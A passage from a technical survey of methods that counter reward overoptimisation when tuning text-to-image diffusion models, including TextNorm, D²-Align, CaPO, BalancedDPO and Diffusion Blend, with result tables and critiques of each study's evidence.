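For simple prompts, a rule can produce the alternatives, such as the same object in different numbers. For other prompts, Kim and colleagues used GPT-4, giving it examples of common failures. The choice of alternatives matters a lot. On their TIA2 benchmark, PickScore alone averaged an AUROC of 0.764. Normalising it with GPT-4's prompts raised this to 0.780, but using random prompts lowered it to 0.641. Combining the normalised PickScore with a normalised ImageReward, with a penalty when the two models disagree, gave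 0.822, so on this measure most of the improvement came from adding the second model. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Kim and colleagues adjusted the temperature and the disagreement penalty on the same benchmark.

They then used the combined score to tune Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 30 prompts, and three annotators compared the resulting images in sets of four. In the milder of two training methods, they generated 100 images for each prompt and trained the model on the ten with the highest scores. The TextNorm models won about twice as often on prompt match as models tuned on the ordinary rewards, with similar or slightly better image quality. With the other method, DDPO, the gain in prompt match was larger, but image quality declined.

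Kim and colleagues suspect that quality fell because the annotations they used to adjust TextNorm were mainly about prompt match. The formula itself may be another reason. If a sharp, well-lit image gets one extra point whichever prompt goes with it, every term in the formula is multiplied by the same amount, so the final score doesn't change. TextNorm therefore cancels any preference that doesn't depend on the prompt. This removes an unwanted preference for glossy images, but also the reward for good anatomy and lighting. A developer who uses TextNorm with a strong training method needs a separate check on image quality.

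### Shifting the prompt inside the reward

Chen and colleagues directly target the bias toward glossy images. They noticed that HPSv2.1 gave a glossy image a lower score when they added "realistic" to the prompt. Choosing such words by hand is slow and limited, so their method, D²-Align, learns a correction to the prompt's embedding instead.

HPSv2.1 scores an image by the cosine between the image's embedding and the prompt's embedding e. D²-Align learns a vector b and forms two shifted prompts, e₊ from e + b and e₋ from e − b, each rescaled to length 1. The corrected prompt embedding is

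ẽ = e₋ + ω(e₊ − e₋)

Chen and colleagues set ω = 1.5, which makes this close to e + 2b when b is small. The reward then compares the image with ẽ instead of e.

Training has two stages. The first keeps the generator fixed and adjusts b to maximize the score of the generator's images. The second trains the generator to raise the corrected reward, with b held fixed.

D²-Align's first stage uses no human judgements of gloss or realism, so it isn't obvious why it should correct a bias. One plausible explanation is that it moves the prompt's embedding towards the look of the untuned model's images, which reduces how much higher a glossy image scores than an ordinary one. If so, D²-Align works partly like a penalty, applied through the reward, for moving away from the base model.

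The table compares D²-Align with Flow-GRPO, which lost the most variety in Chen and colleagues' runs on FLUX.1-dev.

| Score | Base model | Flow-GRPO | D²-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 (the reward) | 0.310 | 0.367 | 0.343 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.42 | 5.89 | 6.45 |
| CLIP score | 0.315 | 0.283 | 0.323 |
| GenEval | 0.663 | 0.517 | 0.636 |
| Style coverage | 0.179 | 0.044 | 0.253 |
| Tone variety | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.412 |

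D²-Align maintained or improved every score in the table except GenEval, which fell slightly. It also had the best win rate in Chen and colleagues' user study. But it raised the original reward by only 0.033, compared with 0.057 for Flow-GRPO, and a smaller rise usually does less damage.

Chen and colleagues also trained Flow-GRPO with the CLIP score added to its reward, which allows a closer comparison. That model matched D²-Align on HPSv2.1 and GenEval, but its style coverage was only 0.133. So D²-Align's main advantage at that level of reward is variety. Some of this advantage may come from a training technique it shares with SRPO, which also increased style coverage. D²-Align's correction also seems to help, because results got worse on every measure when Chen and colleagues left it out.

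The method requires an extra training stage, and the vector takes about 2,000 steps to work reliably. The formula also needs a reward that compares separate image and text embeddings, as HPSv2.1 does. A reward such as HPSv3, which processes the image and text together, would need a different correction.

### Returning to the base model during sampling

An overoptimised generator may not need retraining. Jena and colleagues propose annealed importance guidance, which combines the tuned model with the base model during sampling. The early steps mostly follow the base model, and the later steps increasingly follow the tuned one.

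The reason for this order is that the early steps settle the main form of the image, such as the pose and the background, and the later ones add fine detail. A KL penalty restrains all the steps. Jena and colleagues argue that this protects too little of the variety in the early steps and blocks too many of the improvements in the later ones. The penalty also keeps the tuned model close to the base model's style, even when the tuning is meant to change it.

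In one example, SDXL was tuned on PickScore with DRaFT and prompted for an astronaut riding a rainbow unicorn. The images scored highly but had nearly the same pose and background. Annealed importance guidance restored the variety and kept much of the images' polish. The tests covered Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL, each tuned on PickScore and on HPSv2. In a user study, people found the images made with annealed importance guidance more varied and better in quality than those from the DRaFT models.

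The user can change the guidance strength for each image, so trying another setting does not require a new 32-hour run. But the developer has to keep both models available.

The base model decides the layout under this method, so it suits a tuned generator that repeats the same composition. Oversaturated colour and excessive texture may remain, because the tuned model still controls the final steps. If tuning taught the generator to place objects correctly or draw the right number of them, some of that improvement may disappear. A developer should therefore check GenEval or a similar measure again with the guidance switched on.

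### Adding a score for visible defects

Some damage persists because the reward doesn't detect it. Hong and colleagues tested whether common scores can detect artefacts such as distorted bodies and objects, using pairs of images in which only one had an artefact. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, and the aesthetic score did so in 42%, which is worse than chance. Tuning a generator on either score therefore does little to discourage errors such as a third arm or a bent racket.

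The proposed remedy is ArtifactReward, a small reward model built from about 200 images. It chose the clean image 80% of the time. Preference models need hundreds of thousands of comparisons, but recognizing an extra limb is a much narrower task than learning human taste, and people are less likely to disagree about it.

Hong and colleagues then tuned the small Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and ArtifactReward together. Compared with tuning on HPSv2 alone, this raised the WISE realism rating from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetics rating from 0.61 to 0.55. The base model's aesthetics rating was 0.38, so the model kept about three quarters of its gain in aesthetics, which is a good tradeoff for most uses given the added realism.

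ArtifactReward still misjudges one pair in five, and a generator could learn to make defects that it misses. Because so few images are needed, a developer can update ArtifactReward during tuning by adding examples of new defects from the generator's latest images and retraining it.

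## Training on several scores at once

Hong and colleagues' run with HPSv2 and ArtifactReward is a small example of multi-reward training, in which a developer tunes a generator on several scores together so that each can limit overfitting to the others. The developer has to decide how much of one score to give up for another, and training then builds that tradeoff into the generator's weights.

### Weighted sums

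The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose a generator makes five images from one prompt, and each gets a preference score and a prompt-alignment score between 0 and 1. The last column shows the weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 for preference and 0.2 for alignment.

| Image | Preference | Alignment | Equal weights | 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
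| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

B ranks first with equal weights. With the other weights, the top choice is A, which people like but which matches the prompt poorly. The right choice depends on what the users want, so it can't be determined from the scores.

The range of each score also affects the result. If the preference model gave the same ratings on a scale from 0 to 10, equal weights would choose A, with 9.3 points against 7.7 for B. Real scores differ this much in range. In *BalancedDPO*, Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured four scores on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found standard deviations of 0.105 for the aesthetic score, 0.046 for CLIP, 0.013 for HPS and 0.009 for PickScore. In a plain sum, a typical difference in the aesthetic score therefore counts about eight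 times as much as a typical difference in HPS. The average level of each score doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every image's score doesn't change how the images compare.

Dividing each score by its standard deviation makes their ranges comparable, but some scores are still easier to raise than others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo on CLIP, HPS, and the ICT and HP scores from their earlier work. With equal weights, the tuned model beat the base model in 83% of comparisons on HPS, but in only 47% to 52% on the other three. When they gave ICT and HP four times the weight of CLIP and HPS, the win rate on HPS fell only to 80%, and the win rate on HP rose from 52% to 57%.

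HP probably had little influence because its range is narrow. On three prompts that Ba and colleagues examined, its standard deviation was about a tenth of HPS's. ICT had the widest range of the four scores but hardly rose, perhaps because it is hard to improve. Even a model tuned on ICT alone beat the base model on ICT only 57% of the time.

Searching for better weights takes a lot of compute. Testing five values for each of four weights requires up to 625 training runs, one for each combination.

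### The Pareto frontier

Another approach is to discard only the images that are clearly worse. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every metric and higher on at least one. B dominates D and E, but no image dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto frontier. Finding the frontier requires no weights and doesn't depend on the range of each score.

A weighted sum with positive weights always chooses an image on the frontier, but it can't choose every image there. If B scored 0.58 on both measures, neither A nor C would dominate it. But whatever the weights, either A or C would have a total of at least 0.60, so a weighted sum would never choose B.

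Whole models can be compared the same way, by their average scores. Going from B to A raises the preference score and lowers the alignment score, which only selects another point on the frontier. An image that scored 0.8 on both would dominate B and C, so a generator that learned to make it would have moved the frontier. A good multi-reward method should move the frontier, since a developer can reach other points on the existing one by changing how the scores are weighted.

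The two aims conflict more as a model approaches the frontier. When Ba and colleagues tuned on CLIP alone, the CLIP score rose by 3.4% in the first 200 steps, while HPS and HP, which estimate human preference, each fell by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, but HPS was down 2.8% and HP 4.4%.

Parrot, a reinforcement learning method from 2024, applied the frontier to tuning image generators. It trains on the non-dominated images in each batch, which in the example are A, B and C. This limits the damage from a badly chosen weight, but it doesn't favour balanced images such as B, because A also counts as a good image despite its poor alignment. Parrot also trains a network that expands the user's prompt.

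The frontier also becomes less selective as a developer adds scores. If the scores were unrelated, a batch of 16 images would average 3.4 images on the frontier with two scores, 6.5 with three and 9.5 with four. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which keeps these numbers lower, but with enough scores almost every image is on the frontier.

### Win rates and frontiers in CaPO

CaPO, the method that Lee and colleagues also tested on single rewards, combines a common scale with pairs drawn from the frontier. It starts with N images that the base model made from one prompt (16 in their experiments). For each score r, it replaces the value for image i with the image's average chance of beating the others:

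R(i) = [sum over all j ≠ i of 1/(1 + e^−(r(i) − r(j)))] / (N − 1)

An image's win rate is the Bradley-Terry formula averaged over its rivals. Three images with PickScores of 23, 22 and 21 would get win rates of 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. The win rates always average 0.5 over all the images, whatever the original scale. Because the rivals come from the base model, a win rate of 0.81 means the image should beat the base model's typical output about 81% of the time, if the preference model is right.

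CaPO then forms training pairs by taking preferred images from the upper frontier and rejected images from the lower frontier, which contains the images that don't dominate any other. In the example, the upper frontier is A, B and C, and the lower frontier is E alone, so CaPO pairs each of A, B and C with E and ignores D. Choosing the images with the highest and lowest weighted sums would have given only the pair B and E.

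The tuned model then learns from each pair through a regression loss:

loss = (R⁺ − R⁻ − β(u⁺ − u⁻))²

R⁺ and R⁻ are the win rates of the preferred and rejected images, averaged over all the scores. The terms u⁺ and u⁻ measure how much better the tuned model predicts the noise in each image than the base model does. If the numbers in the example were win rates, the averages would be 0.7 for B and 0.2 for E, so the target gap would be 0.5. For A and E it would be 0.4. Unlike ordinary DPO, this method stops pushing a pair apart once β(u⁺ − u⁻) reaches the target, and going further raises the loss.

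CaPO still weights the scores, because the average in R counts them all equally. The conversion to win rates also gives some scores more influence than others. VQAScore was not trained on comparisons, so Lee and colleagues approximate its win rate as s/(s + s′), where s and s′ are the scores of the two images. An image with a VQAScore of 0.95 has only a 54% chance of beating one with 0.80. A one-point lead on VILA, the ten-point aesthetic rating, gives a 73% chance. The target gap may therefore depend more on aesthetics than on how well the images match the prompt.

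The preferred image also doesn't have to dominate the rejected one. If the batch contained a sixth image with a preference score of 0.1 and an alignment score of 0.6, that image would dominate no others and would join E on the lower frontier. CaPO could then pair it with A, which would train the generator to prefer A even though A has half the alignment score of the rejected image.

Lee and colleagues tuned SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD3-M) on MPS, VQAScore and VILA together and compared three ways of combining the scores. "Summed" chooses the images with the highest and lowest total, "merged" averages the weights of three models tuned separately, and "frontier" uses the method above. The table gives average scores.

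| Method | SDXL: MPS | SDXL: VQAScore | SDXL: VILA | SD3-M: MPS | SD3-M: VQAScore | SD3-M: VILA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11.30 | 0.826 | 5.953 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.793 |
| DPO, summed | 11.48 | 0.829 | 6.193 | 13.50 | 0.910 | 5.832 |
| DPO, merged | 11.46 | 0.830 | 6.227 | 13.39 | 0.908 | 5.875 |
| DPO, frontier | 11.54 | 0.834 | 6.294 | 13.55 | 0.909 | 5.922 |
| CaPO, summed | 11.62 | 0.834 | 6.258 | 13.56 | 0.912 | 5.833 |
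| CaPO, merged | 11.44 | 0.835 | 6.259 | 13.60 | 0.911 | 5.896 |
| CaPO, frontier | 11.66 | 0.839 | 6.340 | 13.58 | 0.914 | 5.943 |

On SDXL, CaPO with frontier pairs has the best average on all three scores, so by these measures it moved the frontier. On SD3-M, the merged CaPO model has a slightly higher MPS than CaPO with frontier pairs, and neither model dominates the other.

CaPO trained on all three scores beat SDXL on MPS about as often as CaPO trained on MPS alone (61.2% and 61.1%). The three-score model won more often on VQAScore than the model trained only on VQAScore (54.6% against 53.2%), but less often on VILA, which measures beauty, than the model trained only on VILA (79.2% against 83.1%).

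But the gains from frontier pairs are modest. The summed version of CaPO also used win rates, added with equal weights, so it had already avoided the problem of different ranges, and nobody searched for better weights for the sum. Weighting the loss differently at each noise level mattered at least as much. Without it, CaPO's win rate fell from 79.2% to 70.8% on VILA and from 61.2% to 56.5% on MPS. All the methods in the table used this loss weighting, so it doesn't explain the differences between them.

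All of these figures come from the scores used in training, which Lee and colleagues also used to decide which saved version of each model to keep. They ran three outside tests on the final models. On GenEval, CaPO raised SDXL from 0.55 to 0.59 and SD3-M from 0.68 to 0.71. SDXL improved most at counting, from 0.39 to 0.48, while its score for positioning objects stayed at 0.15. On T2I-CompBench, the earlier version of the benchmark that Kasaei and colleagues used, CaPO raised five of the six scores for SDXL and all six for SD3-M. Lee and colleagues ran these two benchmarks only on the frontier version, so the results support CaPO as a whole but don't show that frontier pairs work better than a sum of the scores.

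In the last test, a user study, five people judged each of 200 pairs of images. CaPO received 54.5% of the votes against SDXL, 53.5% against SD3-M and 52.0% against Diffusion-DPO. With 1,000 votes in each comparison, the margin of error is at least three points, so the result against Diffusion-DPO is consistent with no difference. People preferred CaPO to SDXL, but by far less than its 79.2% win rate on VILA would suggest.

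### Letting the scores vote

BalancedDPO avoids the problem of differing score ranges by ignoring the size of the difference between two images' scores. Tamboli and colleagues take the image pairs in Pick-a-Pic, discard the users' choices, and relabel each pair by a majority vote of HPS, CLIP, PickScore and the aesthetic score. They then train on these labels with ordinary Diffusion-DPO, except that every 100 steps they replace the reference model in the loss with the current model. This lets the generator keep moving away from the base model.

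Voting ignores how much better the winning image is. In the earlier example, A beats B by 0.2 on preference and loses by 0.4 on alignment, but each score has one vote. If a third score slightly favours A, A wins two votes to one, and training moves the generator towards the image with poor alignment. Tamboli and colleagues acknowledge that voting discards this information, and argue that it stops a noisy score with extreme values from dominating the others. They also suggest weighted votes for developers who trust some scores more, but those developers would again have to choose the weights.

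With four votes per pair, ties are possible. If the votes were independent coin tosses, 37.5% of pairs would be tied, though related scores agree more often than coin tosses do. The voting formula gives zero for a tie, so a tied pair would have no effect on training. But under the accompanying explanation, the second image wins whenever the first lacks a majority, which would make a tied pair's label arbitrary.

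The four scores are also not independent, since they all contain a version of CLIP's image network. If HPS and PickScore share an error, that error counts twice in the vote.

The next table gives the percentage of Pick-a-Pic prompts on which each tuned model beat Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each score, the comparison uses the best of five images from each model.

| Labels based on | HPS | CLIP | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
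|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 89.9 | 49.5 | 56.9 | 14.5 |
| CLIP | 11.5 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 63.3 |
| PickScore | 80.5 | 58.3 | 43.8 | 47.8 |
| Aesthetic score | 52.2 | 26.9 | 56.2 | 57.6 |
| Plain sum | 69.7 | 31.7 | 53.5 | 53.5 |
| Sum after normalising | 84.3 | 42.5 | 60.3 | 62.2 |
| Majority vote | 85.2 | 78.5 | 64.3 | 69.4 |

The plain sum gives results close to those of the aesthetic score alone on three of the four measures, as expected given the aesthetic score's much wider range. Normalising the scores helps, but the model still loses on CLIP more often than it wins. Only the majority vote clearly improves all four measures.

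Training on the vote even beats training on CLIP alone by 20 points on CLIP. This gap may not show that the frontier moved far, because the single-score runs are a doubtful baseline. The model trained on PickScore won only 43.8% of the time against the base model on PickScore itself, which suggests that training on these labels didn't work well.

The high win rates also come with very small changes in the average scores. HPS rose from 0.2708 to 0.2745, about 0.3 standard deviations, and PickScore rose from 0.1897 to 0.1899, about 0.02 standard deviations. A model can win often by tiny amounts that a user might not notice.

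Much of the improvement depended on updating the reference model. With voting but a fixed reference model, the win rates were 63.0% on HPS, 60.9% on CLIP, 47.1% on PickScore and 53.9% on the aesthetic score. A developer who adopts voting without the updates can expect much lower win rates than those in the last row of the table.

BalancedDPO's results on other generators vary. It beat Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SD3-M on all four scores, with win rates between 58% and 69%. On SDXL with the Pick-a-Pic prompts, it won 98% of comparisons on HPS and 88% on CLIP, but only 44% on the aesthetic score. With PartiPrompts prompts, still on SDXL, it won 66% on the aesthetic score, so the trade-off between scores depends on the prompts.

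Tamboli and colleagues evaluated every model with the same four scores they had used to label the training pairs by vote, and they report no human ratings. This makes the comparison with Diffusion-DPO one-sided. BalancedDPO won 73% of those comparisons on HPS, but Diffusion-DPO was trained on people's choices rather than HPS. The evidence that the pictures are really better is weaker for BalancedDPO than for the other methods discussed here.

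### Why adding rewards is not enough

A generator may be unable to exploit four scores at once. Ba and colleagues tested this by counting how often a tuned model's image beats the base model's image on every score, and how often it loses on every score. If the two models were equally good and the scores were unrelated, the tuned model's image would win on both of two scores 25% of the time and on all four about 6% of the time.

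The next table gives percentages for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. The ratios are the weights of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS.

| Tuned on | Wins on HP | Wins on HPS | Wins on both ICT and HP | Wins on all four | Loses on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 90.3 | 57.3 | 36.2 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| HPS alone | 41.7 | 88.3 | 20.8 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum, 1:1:1:1 | 52.1 | 83.0 | 26.6 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Sum, 2:3:2:3 | 56.4 | 86.0 | 28.3 | 13.4 | 2.6 |
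| Sum with targets for each prompt | 56.9 | 82.5 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 3.5 |
| Optimal transport | 85.2 | 61.7 | 48.0 | 17.1 | 2.4 |

Each of the models tuned on an ordinary weighted sum won on all four scores less often than the model tuned on HP alone. They also lost on all four slightly less often, so the extra rewards gave some protection. But their training curves later deteriorated, and people saw oversaturated colours and other damage in their images.

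Ba and colleagues blame the use of the same target score for every prompt, although some prompts allow higher scores than others. Existing methods often minimise C − (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + …), where C is the target and the sum is the weighted total of the scores. If good images for one prompt reach a total of 0.6 and those for another reach 0.9, a target of 0.9 pushes the first prompt's images beyond the total that good images can reach.

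The constant C disappears from the gradient, so it can't be the cause. Training is the same whether C is 0.9 or 100, and the loss always rewards a higher score. The method's real change is to give each prompt targets, past which the loss stops doing so. This alone helped little. Adding targets for each prompt to a weighted sum raised wins on all four scores from 13.4%, for the best ordinary sum, to only 13.7%.

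Before training, their full method generates 50 images from each prompt and keeps the score pairs (or longer lists of scores) on the frontier as targets. During training, it takes new images that these targets dominate and moves their scores towards the targets. It uses optimal transport to match images to targets so that the total squared distance between their scores is as small as possible.

Suppose the targets were only A and C from the first example, and the generator made E, at (0.2, 0.2), and another poor image at (0.3, 0.1). Sending E to C and the other image to A costs 0.40 each, for a total of 0.80. The opposite matching costs 1.00. Optimal transport therefore moves each image towards the end of the frontier that it can reach more easily, instead of pushing both in one direction fixed by weights.

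The method also removes rewards during training. Every 100 steps, GPT-4o inspects sample images for the kinds of damage each reward typically causes. If it finds any, training drops the reward that seems responsible and returns to an earlier saved version of the model. In the main run, training dropped HPS at step 200, after colours became oversaturated and vertical stripes appeared. It dropped CLIP at step 600, after textures became blurred and pixelated, which left only ICT and HP. From step 800, the targets came from the best of the generator's own new images, so the frontier could advance as the generator improved.

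A four-reward run began to fail within 200 steps even with a separate frontier for each prompt. When all four rewards were kept throughout training, only 7.4% of images improved on all four scores. Dropping CLIP and HPS roughly doubled this share to 14.9%, even though both still counted among the four scores. Adding the later stage raised it to 17.1%.

The choice of rewards to keep is less well supported. Ba and colleagues call ICT and HP "strong" because they predict 88% of preferences correctly, compared with 73% for HPS and 60% for CLIP. But these figures count preferences for the detailed images that a rule labelled as best, and ICT and HP learned from that rule. On the human-labelled pairs in the group's 2025 paper, HPSv2 did slightly better than either.

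GPT-4o agreed with experts about damage in 90.5% of 200 test cases, but finding the cause is harder. For one prompt, experts attributed damage that began at step 200 to HPS. By then, the average HPS score had fallen slightly, from 0.256 to 0.253, while ICT had risen from 0.78 to 0.83. A reward that a generator is exploiting should normally rise, so ICT is at least as plausible a cause.

Compared with the model tuned on HP alone, the optimal transport model won more often on ICT and HPS but less often on HP and CLIP, so it makes a different tradeoff among the four scores. Its high rate of joint wins on ICT and HP is less impressive because the last stage of training used those two rewards. The fairest comparison would have been with a model tuned only on ICT and HP, but the table of weighted sums doesn't include one.

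The evidence from measures not used as rewards is better. The model had the highest average of all the tuned models on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, though PickScore rose only from 22.74 to 22.82. Ten annotators who compared images for prompt match and visual appeal preferred the model to the base model 76% of the time, to the 2:3:2:3 sum 80% and to the HP model 61%.

Ba and colleagues used 300 prompts in this study, but all seven published percentages match whole numbers out of 93, which suggests fewer than 300 comparisons. With 93 comparisons, the margin of error on the 61% result would be about ten points, so the advantage over tuning on HP alone is likely but not certain.

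### Combining HPS with an object detector

Two rewards can still be better than one if they detect different faults. Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro on HPSv2 and the GDino detector together. During training, the combination gave steadier and more moderate gains than either reward alone.

With both rewards, HPSv2 still dominated, and the pictures were still oversaturated and unrealistic. Distorted objects and bodies also remained, because neither reward reliably detects them.

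The combination did much better on WISE, the benchmark that GPT-4o scores and that played no part in training.

| Model and reward | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| 1B, GDino | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| 1B, HPSv2 and GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| 7B, base model | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| 7B, HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| 7B, GDino | 0.445 | 0.517 | 0.544 |
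| 7B, HPSv2 and GDino | 0.478 | 0.570 | 0.676 |

With the larger model, HPSv2 alone improved aesthetics but lowered consistency and realism. Adding the detector raised all three ratings above those of the base model and of either reward alone. This is the clearest case in these experiments of a trade-off frontier moving on measures that the training did not use. With the smaller model, the combination improved aesthetics slightly less than HPSv2 alone but had better consistency and realism.

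Using more rewards did not bring a similar improvement. T2I-R1, a separate method that uses HPS, GDino, ORM and a network that answers questions about images, scored 0.466 for consistency, 0.593 for realism and 0.673 for aesthetics on the larger model. Compared with training on HPSv2 and GDino, it scored higher on realism but lower on consistency and aesthetics. T2I-R1 may differ in more than its rewards, but the result fits the earlier experiments. A developer should add a reward because it detects a fault that the others miss, then check that it doesn't dominate the sum or introduce a fault of its own.

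## Setting the balance when the image is generated

Tuning a model on several rewards fixes the balance between them during training. With CaPO and BalancedDPO, for example, a developer who wants a different balance has to train again. Other methods leave the balance adjustable when the image is generated, so one system can serve both a user who needs an accurate diagram and a user who wants an attractive portrait.

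### The guidance scale

The oldest control of this kind, classifier-free guidance, uses no reward. During training, developers leave out some of the captions, so the network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. To generate an image, a program makes both predictions at every step and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = ε(x) + s · (ε(x, p) − ε(x))

Here ε(x) is the prediction for the unfinished image x without a prompt, ε(x, p) is the prediction with prompt p, and s is the guidance scale. A scale of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt. If one value in the prediction is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95.

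Guidance resembles tuning on a reward. It roughly multiplies each image's probability by P(prompt | image) raised to the power s − 1, which favours images that make the prompt easy to guess. In the formula for p*, the reward would be log P(prompt | image), and s − 1 would replace 1/β. A high guidance scale s therefore has much the same effect as a weak KL penalty.

Early papers on text-to-image diffusion, including those on OpenAI's GLIDE (2021) and Google's Imagen (2022), plotted this trade-off as CLIP score against FID. FID measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real photographs, and it gets worse when images become less realistic or less varied. Raising the guidance scale past a low value improved the CLIP score but worsened FID. Those models are outdated, but guidance still has side effects. In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) raised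 the scale in FLUX.1 Kontext, an image editor. Its edits followed the instructions more closely, but the colours became more saturated.

The guidance scale needs no extra training, but it controls only how strongly the prompt influences the image. A user can't use it to ask for more beauty or fewer distorted hands.

### Averaging the weights of tuned copies

Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, can balance any set of rewards. The developer tunes one copy of the base model on each reward, then averages the copies' network weights in the chosen proportions:

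θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂, with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The result is a single network of the usual size, so each image costs no more than before.

Averaging works best when the copies start from the same base model and stay close to it. In a toy network whose output is the product of its two weights, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give 1, but their average, (0, 0), gives 0. Two copies that start at (1, 1) and move only slightly, to (1.1, 1) and (1, 1.1), both give 1.1, and their average gives 1.1025. If they move to (3, 1) and (1, 3), both give 3 but their average gives 4, because the error grows with the square of the distance moved.

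Many developers tune with LoRA, which stores each change as the product of two small matrices. They should average the products, because averaging the matrices separately introduces the same kind of error.

Overoptimised copies are therefore poor candidates for averaging. They have usually moved far from the base model, so the averaged network may behave like neither copy. Averaging also combines the copies' faults: if training on one reward made a copy oversaturate colours and training on another made a second copy draw bare backgrounds, even a perfect mixture will do both to some degree.

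A remark in the *Krea 2 Technical Report* fits this explanation. Lee and colleagues merged versions of their model tuned for different visual domains. They say merging helps less towards the end of training because the improvements start to conflict, but they give no measurements.

### Mixing the steps instead of the weights

Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Blend*, also tune one copy per reward, but they keep the copies separate and mix their denoising steps. The derivation starts from p*, the ideal result of tuning with a KL penalty. To sample from p*, a generator has to add a correction to each of the base model's steps. The correction moves the unfinished image x_t in the direction that most quickly raises

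log E[e^(r(x₀)/β) | x_t]

Here x₀ is a finished image, and E is the average over the images that the base model might produce from x_t. Because of the exponential, the correction for a sum of two rewards is not the sum of their separate corrections.

Cheng and colleagues replace this expression with the average of r(x₀)/β, which has no exponential. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the corrections now add up. Each tuned copy's step already contains the base step and the correction for its own reward, which gives

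step for w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ ≈ w₁ · (step of copy 1) + w₂ · (step of copy 2)

The approximation is good when the unfinished image already largely determines the final reward, as it usually does late in the process. If two outcomes are equally likely and have rewards of 0 and 1, the exact expression is 0.62 and the approximation is 0.5 at β = 1, but at β = 0.1 they are 9.31 and 5. A constant gap would be harmless because the correction depends only on how the expression changes with the image, but the gap usually varies. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when the penalty is very weak. Mixing steps avoids the problems of averaging weights, but it still needs copies that are not already overfitted.

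Running two copies at every step roughly doubles the compute needed for an image. A version that needs less compute picks one copy at random for each step, with probabilities equal to the weights. In the limit of many small steps, this gives the same distribution of images as mixing.

To test both versions, Cheng and colleagues tuned one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward and another with VILA, using 25 prompts about coloured objects. They also trained a separate model for each balance to estimate the best result tuning could achieve. The table shows average ImageReward and VILA scores on 1,000 new prompts, with VILA rescaled to run from −2 to 2. The untuned model scored −0.22 on ImageReward and −0.14 on VILA.

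| Method | Weight of 0.2 on ImageReward | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained | 0.24, 0.38 | 0.34, 0.14 | 0.43, −0.11 | 5.46 |
| Diffusion Blend | 0.05, 0.38 | 0.27, 0.21 | 0.36, −0.01 | 11.11 |
| One random copy per step | 0.07, 0.36 | 0.31, 0.14 | 0.37, −0.04 | 5.64 |
| Soup | −0.20, 0.23 | −0.12, −0.04 | 0.21, −0.14 | 5.46 |

Diffusion Blend kept 92% to 100% of the gain from separate training, measured by adding the two scores with the chosen weights. The random version kept 90% to 96%, and the soup kept 59%, 24% and 65% at the three balances.

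The soup also did worse than alternating between the two copies would have. The ImageReward copy scored 0.41 and −0.17, and the VILA copy scored −0.19 and 0.47. Using each for half of the images would average 0.11 and 0.15, well above the soup's −0.12 and −0.04. Each copy trained on about 96,000 generated images from only 25 prompts, so their weights may have diverged too far for averaging to work.

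Soups also got worse as the number of rewards grew. With equal weights, Diffusion Blend's average gain over the base model fell from 0.46 with two rewards to 0.41 with four, while the soup's fell from 0.14 to 0.05. But with four rewards, the full version of Diffusion Blend has to run four copies of the model at every step, which makes the random version more attractive.

Cheng and colleagues also tested two directly conflicting rewards, VILA and one that favoured images that compress into small JPEG files. Such images tend to be smooth and plain. At equal weights, Diffusion Blend scored 1.00 on compression and 0.18 on VILA, while the soup scored 0.30 and 0.02.

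Another option is to search for high rewards during generation. CoDe repeatedly generates 20 candidates and continues from the best, and it needs no tuned copies of the model. With a weight of 0.8 on ImageReward, its weighted total was slightly higher than Diffusion Blend's (0.31 against 0.29), but lower at the other two balances. It also took 185 seconds per image.

These results show that mixing steps raises the chosen scores efficiently, but not that people would prefer the images, because Cheng and colleagues used the same scores for tuning and evaluation. They also don't show how far human preference and CLIP scores conflict. Cheng and colleagues treat ImageReward as a measure of prompt match, but it was trained on people's overall preferences.

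### Adjusting the strength of the tuning

The same derivation lets a user change the strength of the KL penalty after training. The program mixes the tuned model's step with the base model's:

step = (1 − λ) · (base model's step) + λ · (tuned model's step)

Combining the base and tuned models with a weight λ approximates a model tuned with a penalty of β/λ, where β is the penalty used to tune the original model. Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 2 gives roughly a model tuned with half the penalty. Annealed importance guidance also combines the two models, but it shifts towards the tuned one as the image is generated, whereas λ stays fixed.

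In Cheng and colleagues' tests with ImageReward, setting the strength at generation gave an average reward close to that of models retrained at each strength. Values above 1 sometimes corrected an object's colour that the retrained model got wrong. But they also push the generator further towards whatever the reward model scores too highly, so values below 1 are safer for a model that already shows damage.

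### Combining the steps as probabilities

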